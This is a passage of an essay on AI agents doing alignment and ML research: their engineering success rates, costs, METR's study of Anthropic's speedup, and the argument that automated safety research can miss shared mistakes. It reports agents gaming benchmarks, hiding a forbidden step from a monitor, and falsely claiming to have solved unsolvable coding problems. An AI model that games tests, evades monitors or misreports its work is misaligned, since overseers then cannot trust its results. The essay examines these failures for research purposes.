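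The team also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The researchers' ideas brought no improvement, which suggests that an experienced researcher need not spend time proposing a starting point for this kind of problem. The comparison doesn't show whether human research in general helped the agents, since both groups had read the same literature.

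People had to guard against cheating by the agents. Chen and colleagues detected it in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The team excluded these runs, but a group without such monitoring might have published some of them as successes.

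Most of this engineering was small in scale. The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and half an hour on a single GPU, so they did not test whether an agent could split a model across eight GPUs or build a pipeline for 33 terabytes of activations. In a larger experiment, the team ran twelve agents for a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. In another, agents built from Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's alignment scores, though the team measured only those ten failures.

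### Which engineering agents can do

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, its estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are averages, and the rates differ greatly between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

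| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The agents did worst at the kind of engineering that Goodfire needed for Kimi and that Anthropic and Google needed to run classifiers in their products. They did best at monitoring training runs, which may mean an engineer is woken less often at night but is a small part of the job.

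An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time may save no time. If a task takes an engineer four hours and checking the agent's attempt takes one, the engineer spends an hour checking and, three times out of four, another four hours doing the task. The average is four hours, the same as without the agent. At a 79% success rate, the average falls to 1.8 hours. This calculation ignores any useful work in failed attempts and assumes, too optimistically, that an hour's checking always reveals a failure. OpenAI found that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. Mislabelled activations in a pipeline like Goodfire's would be such a mistake.

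Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks misrepresent what agents can do at work. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can score, and those tend to be tidier than the tasks people face. He finds that the length of real tasks agents could handle at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. His argument is a good reason not to use Chen's experiment to predict how agents would do in a company's codebase. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast progress, so it would be unwise to plan a five-year hiring programme around the 25%.

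### Judging what to study and what a result means

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies of agents doing less structured research. The agents did all of the engineering, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can do the engineering, which employers struggle to staff, without producing results that researchers accept.

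Kinniment and colleagues reported a similar weakness in AI models in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, the models designed evaluations that METR's staff considered useless and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes this to reinforcement learning having improved models most at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

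The agents in Chen's experiment worked towards benchmarks that people had picked. If agents can improve a model against any good benchmark for about $1,000 but can't design one, good benchmarks become the scarce input. METR already has trouble finding people to build tests, and cheap engineering would give it more reason to want them. A safety team in that position should probably hire someone who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one before hiring another person to run experiments.

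METR's employees were the judges, and they may have had high or unusual standards. A group that needed a hundred adequate tests, rather than one that would give METR new information, might have found more to use.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried about agents whose flawed work looks right than about agents with visibly poor judgement, which are not especially dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead a company to conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

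Research tasks can be divided into "crisp" and "fuzzy" ones. Writing code for an experiment is crisp because experts can agree on whether it works, while deciding what the experiment implies about a more advanced model is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down the rule. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because training an agent to win their approval teaches it their mistakes.

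The most important of these tasks is the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't give the model a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour by combining indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models.

Combining results from AI agents' studies is harder than it looks because the studies may share mistaken assumptions. If five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that makes them all pass it, the risk rises to at least 2%, about 2,000 times higher, although no single test is noticeably worse. Agents with the same weights and training are likely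 to share such assumptions, and because they can produce so many studies, a human reviewer has more shared assumptions to look for.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find than people's. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some would never occur to a person. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called `scheming_test.py`, from which the model would learn that it was being tested. Later, agents may propose solutions that rest on arguments no human can follow. Today's errors are mostly easier to catch, but they are common on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it coding problems that had no solution, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have solved such problems in 29% of cases.

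Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and experiments eventually corrected this shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers can't rely on being corrected eventually, because a company might release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

The difficulty increases as agents move from optimising measures to inventing them. In April 2026, Anthropic described an automated researcher for weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Researchers usually score it by the performance gap recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers but 81% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model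 has recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 70%, of the gap. Bowkis and colleagues class this kind of work, optimising a measure that people have chosen, as an early stage of automation. At a later stage, agents would invent both the problem and the measure, and people would have to decide whether a high score meant anything.

Chen and colleagues partly answer this argument. They cite it as a reason for choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, so that their results don't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the agents' reasoning. The hidden benchmark and the conversations with Petri would also expose a method that worked only on the original tests. This approach keeps agents on problems where people can catch their mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about problems where people can't. Even tasks that look crisp involve choices about which behaviours to test and how to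 build the test.

Another reply is that human researchers also share assumptions, make mistakes and approve of each other's bad papers. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that agents will probably be worse. Their reasons are plausible but based mainly on how agents are trained, not on a comparison of the errors in human and automated research. Researchers could make that comparison by planting errors in both kinds of work and measuring what share reviewers find, then repeating the test as agents improve.

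Neither reply makes the agents less useful as engineers. A person can have an agent write the code for an experiment and still decide what the result means. Problems arise when agents produce more results than people have time to interpret, and someone hands the interpretation to the agents as well.

### Can institutions keep up?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption that more capable agents will automatically produce more useful alignment research. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when agents are capable enough to do it and the risks are growing at the same rate. The paper disagrees, arguing that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers hold the work back more than a lack of intelligence does.

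Agents that write code cannot remove every constraint on alignment research. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for a month and had to rebuild its review process. Agents that wrote more environments would only have made the backlog worse. Better code from agents also cannot remove the headcount rules that prevented some safety teams from growing in 2025.

But the same episodes show that companies can build capacity quickly when their leaders want to. Anthropic moved 150 engineers within a few months, and OpenAI's researchers spent much more time on safety after the Hugging Face attack. Chen's study has three named authors, so a small team can get a lot of work out of agents without a new institution, at least on problems that are easy to score. Better agents might help build institutions too, for instance by taking over routine review.

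The paper's argument is strongest if the critical period is as short as the forecasters say. A month spent rebuilding a review process would use up a sixth of a six-month programme, though it would be a small delay in a ten-year one. A company that expects such a short period would do better to decide beforehand who will check the agents' research, how much computing power that research will get, and who can stop a release because of its results.

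### Who gains most from agents

In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found that senior engineers gain more from AI agents than juniors do. This is probably because experienced engineers can specify a task precisely and recognise a bad solution, which people still have to do when they use agents. A junior may get the same code from the agent but not notice, for example, that it drops every document longer than 4,000 tokens.

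If so, agents could make the shortage of senior staff worse. A senior engineer who can supervise three juniors might get more done with three agents. Choosing agents over juniors is sensible for one organisation, but if most organisations do it, the field will train even fewer of the senior engineers it lacks. Fellowships could teach people to find faults in an agent's work as well as write code themselves.

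AI agents may also help researchers who are weak programmers. A theorist who once had to wait for an engineer can now try an idea on a small model. TechRadar reports that tests of experimental tools at OpenAI now take one day instead of several.

Agents can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than three times the highest salary FAR.AI offered its infrastructure engineer. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, or $5.75 million a year. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay these prices, but a nonprofit would. Chen's agents cost far less, at $4 an hour each, so a small organisation can still do a good deal with agents, though not on the scale of the largest companies.

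OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, so researchers may have answered carelessly, but the answers suggest that some teams already regard agents as a substitute for people.

### How much has AI sped up Anthropic?

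METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure what agents do for a whole company. It covers research into making models more capable, not alignment research, but it is relevant because engineers in both fields build similar experiments.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a METR report that found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded more broadly that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

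Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amdahl's law can reconcile the two numbers. If about half of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole would become 1.9 times faster. The employees may also have overestimated their productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews and has similar problems.

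The amount of code agents write is easier to count, but easy to misread. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, and every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double the output of code or other work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or that much of the extra code is wasted.

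Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by a number σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed. If coding becomes g times faster and researchers divide their time in the best way, code output rises by a factor of

M = 2g^σ / (1 + g^(σ−1))

and research output by a factor of

R = ((1 + g^(σ−1)) / 2)^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding became about 23 times faster and research output rose by a factor of 2.7. As σ approaches 1, the implied coding speedup falls to eightfold, while research output rises by a factor of 2.8. The coding speedup therefore depends heavily on σ, but the gain in research output barely changes and is much smaller than the growth in code. A commenter on the note pointed out that this assumes no code is wasted, so the true gain could be lower. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and that Claude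 checked the mathematics but no second person did.

METR also examined what might limit Anthropic's progress next. It saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted this analysis, which would have been the study's best evidence of what limits research once engineering takes little human effort. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and which of METR's conclusions depended on it.

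Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for a method of training models, but it applies less to how alignment researchers spend their time. Anthropic could publish how many hours its alignment teams spend coding, checking agents' work and deciding what to test, and how those hours have changed, without telling a competitor how to build a better model.
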